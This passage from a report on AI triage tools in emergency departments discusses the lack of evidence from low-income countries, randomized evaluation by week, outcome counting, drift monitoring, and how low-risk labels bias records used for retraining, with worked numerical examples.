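No live evaluation appears to have come from a low-income country. The systematic review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* included six studies published between 2020 and 2025, from South Korea, Germany, Greece, Taiwan and China. None of these is a low-income country, and neither is Türkiye. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* considers how such tools might suit a government hospital in Palestine but doesn't test one there. It cites research from Lebanon in which triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness.

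A hospital with no intensive care unit records no intensive care admissions, so a model trained on its data to predict that outcome would classify nobody as critically ill. If patients keep their own paper records, their electronic histories are empty. Any benefit may be larger where one nurse sorts hundreds of people a day, but nobody can estimate it from results in Connecticut or Sweden.

### What to count after launch

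To get better evidence than a before-and-after comparison provides, a hospital can show nurses the tool's recommendations in randomly chosen weeks, hide them in the others, and compare the two sets of weeks. It should randomize weeks instead of patients because people in the same queue affect one another's waits. If the tool moved half the patients forward, the others would wait longer, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

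The hospital should then follow everyone with a low-risk label, including those whose level a nurse later raised. The time limits below are examples.

| Outcome to count | Time limit | Why the hospital's count may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 7 days | Some people die at home or in another hospital |
| Intensive care or emergency surgery | 24 hours | A full intensive care unit turns people away |
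| Return visit that ends in admission | 72 hours | Patients may return to a different hospital |
| Leaving before a doctor has made a decision | Same visit | Nobody knows what was wrong with them |

Studies often exclude patients who give up and go home. Levin and colleagues excluded 2.2% of visits for this reason, and the published totals imply that the share barely changed, from 2.3% before the launch to 2.2% after it. These patients matter to a hospital because a label that puts them at the back of the queue may make them leave.

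Missed patients are so rare that counting them is a slow way to notice a fault. With cut-off A from the earlier example, a department with 50,000 visits a year would expect to miss about 30 high-risk patients a year, or 2.5 a month. Suppose it raises an alarm in any month with seven or more misses, which would happen by chance only about once in 70 months. If a fault doubled the true rate to five a month, the chance of an alarm would be only 24% each month. The department would take about four months on average to notice the fault, and would miss ten extra patients in that time.

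Changes in the tool's inputs and labels show up much sooner, because they involve every patient. Monitoring them is one way to detect drift, a gradual or sudden change in the patients or records that makes a model less accurate. For example, a software update might stop oxygen readings from reaching the tool, raising the share of patients labeled low-risk from 30% to 36%. The department sees about 960 patients a week, so the number labeled low-risk would rise from 288 to 346. That increase is four times the usual week-to-week variation from chance, so staff could notice it within days. Each week, they should track the share of missing readings, the average predicted risk and the share of low-risk labels, separately for each patient group that the silent test found to be at risk.

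The Swedish trial's monitoring committee checked the model directly by tracking how closely its risk scores matched the NEWS readings that crews later took. Early in the trial, the committee thought the match might be weakening, and the team retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again when the second dispatch centre joined in June 2024. Between updates, they found no steady decline. A triage department could do the same with the first vital signs taken after triage, which it has within hours for most patients.

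Hospitals also need to track overrides over time. If nurses reject fewer labels each month, the tool may have improved or the nurses may be checking it less. The hospital can tell which by measuring the share of wrong labels that nurses catch. If it falls from half to a fifth, they're checking less. In the Swedish trial, the odds that a dispatcher followed the recommendation fell by about 2% a month, which could have been chance. A real decline of that size would reduce the odds by about a fifth over a year.

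Crowding may affect all these figures. *Emergency Care Efficiency vs. Quality* (Hao, Sun and Xu, 2025) examines how crowding influences which patients staff send to a fast track and how those patients fare afterwards. A hospital should record how full the department was at each triage decision to see whether missed patients cluster on the busiest days.

### How a label changes the records

A patient labeled low-risk waits longer and may get fewer tests, and a serious illness may go unrecognized. The hospital's records then show a patient who had nothing serious and went home. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the model will learn that similar patients are low-risk.

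The error can make the tool look accurate. Suppose a department labels 15,000 patients low-risk in a year. The model predicts that 30 of them are high-risk, but 60 are. Because staff have seen the labels, they look less closely and recognize only 32 of the 60. The other 28 go home, and the hospital never learns what happened to them. When the team checks calibration, it finds 32 cases against a prediction of 30 and concludes that the model is working well.

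Random review can reveal the other 28. A computer picks one in ten of the patients labeled low-risk, or 1,500 a year (about four a day), and a clinician who can't see the label assesses them promptly. Some patients get more care than they otherwise would, and none get less. If the reviewers recognize every high-risk patient they see, they will find about six, or 0.4%, while the records of unreviewed patients will still show about 0.2%. Because the patients are chosen at random, the gap can only come from chance or from how staff treated the label.

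With such small numbers, the result could be luck. The model predicts three high-risk patients among the 1,500, and chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. After two years, with 12 cases against six expected, that probability falls to 2%. The hospital can learn faster by reviewing more of the patients just below the cut-off, where missed cases are most likely. For example, it could review half of those patients and one in 20 of the rest. To estimate the total, it would count each case found near the cut-off as two and each one found elsewhere as 20. A single unexpected case in the second group would change the estimate by 20, so the hospital needs to review enough of that group.

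The reviewed patients also provide better data for retraining. The developer can leave out the labelled patients who had no review and count each reviewed patient ten times, so that the reviewed group represents everyone with a label. Leaving out the reviewed patients too would be a mistake, because the training data would then include almost nobody who looked well at triage.

High-risk labels can add treatment confounding to the records. If a warning leads to care that saves a patient, the records show a good outcome, and a model retrained on them will treat similar patients as safe. Reviewing patients labeled low-risk doesn't correct this, because the affected patients were labeled high-risk.

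The weeks in which the hospital hides the recommendations help with both problems, because the labels can't influence anyone's care. In the Swedish trial, only 4,207 of the 51,782 potentially eligible patients were part of a randomized comparison, so the tool could have affected only a small part of the data available for retraining. A hospital that shows a label for every patient has no such unaffected data. It could store the tool's recommendations but hide them in one week out of ten, and use those weeks for retraining and calibration. Patients in those weeks would lose whatever benefit the tool brings, so hiding the recommendations becomes harder to justify as evidence of that benefit grows.
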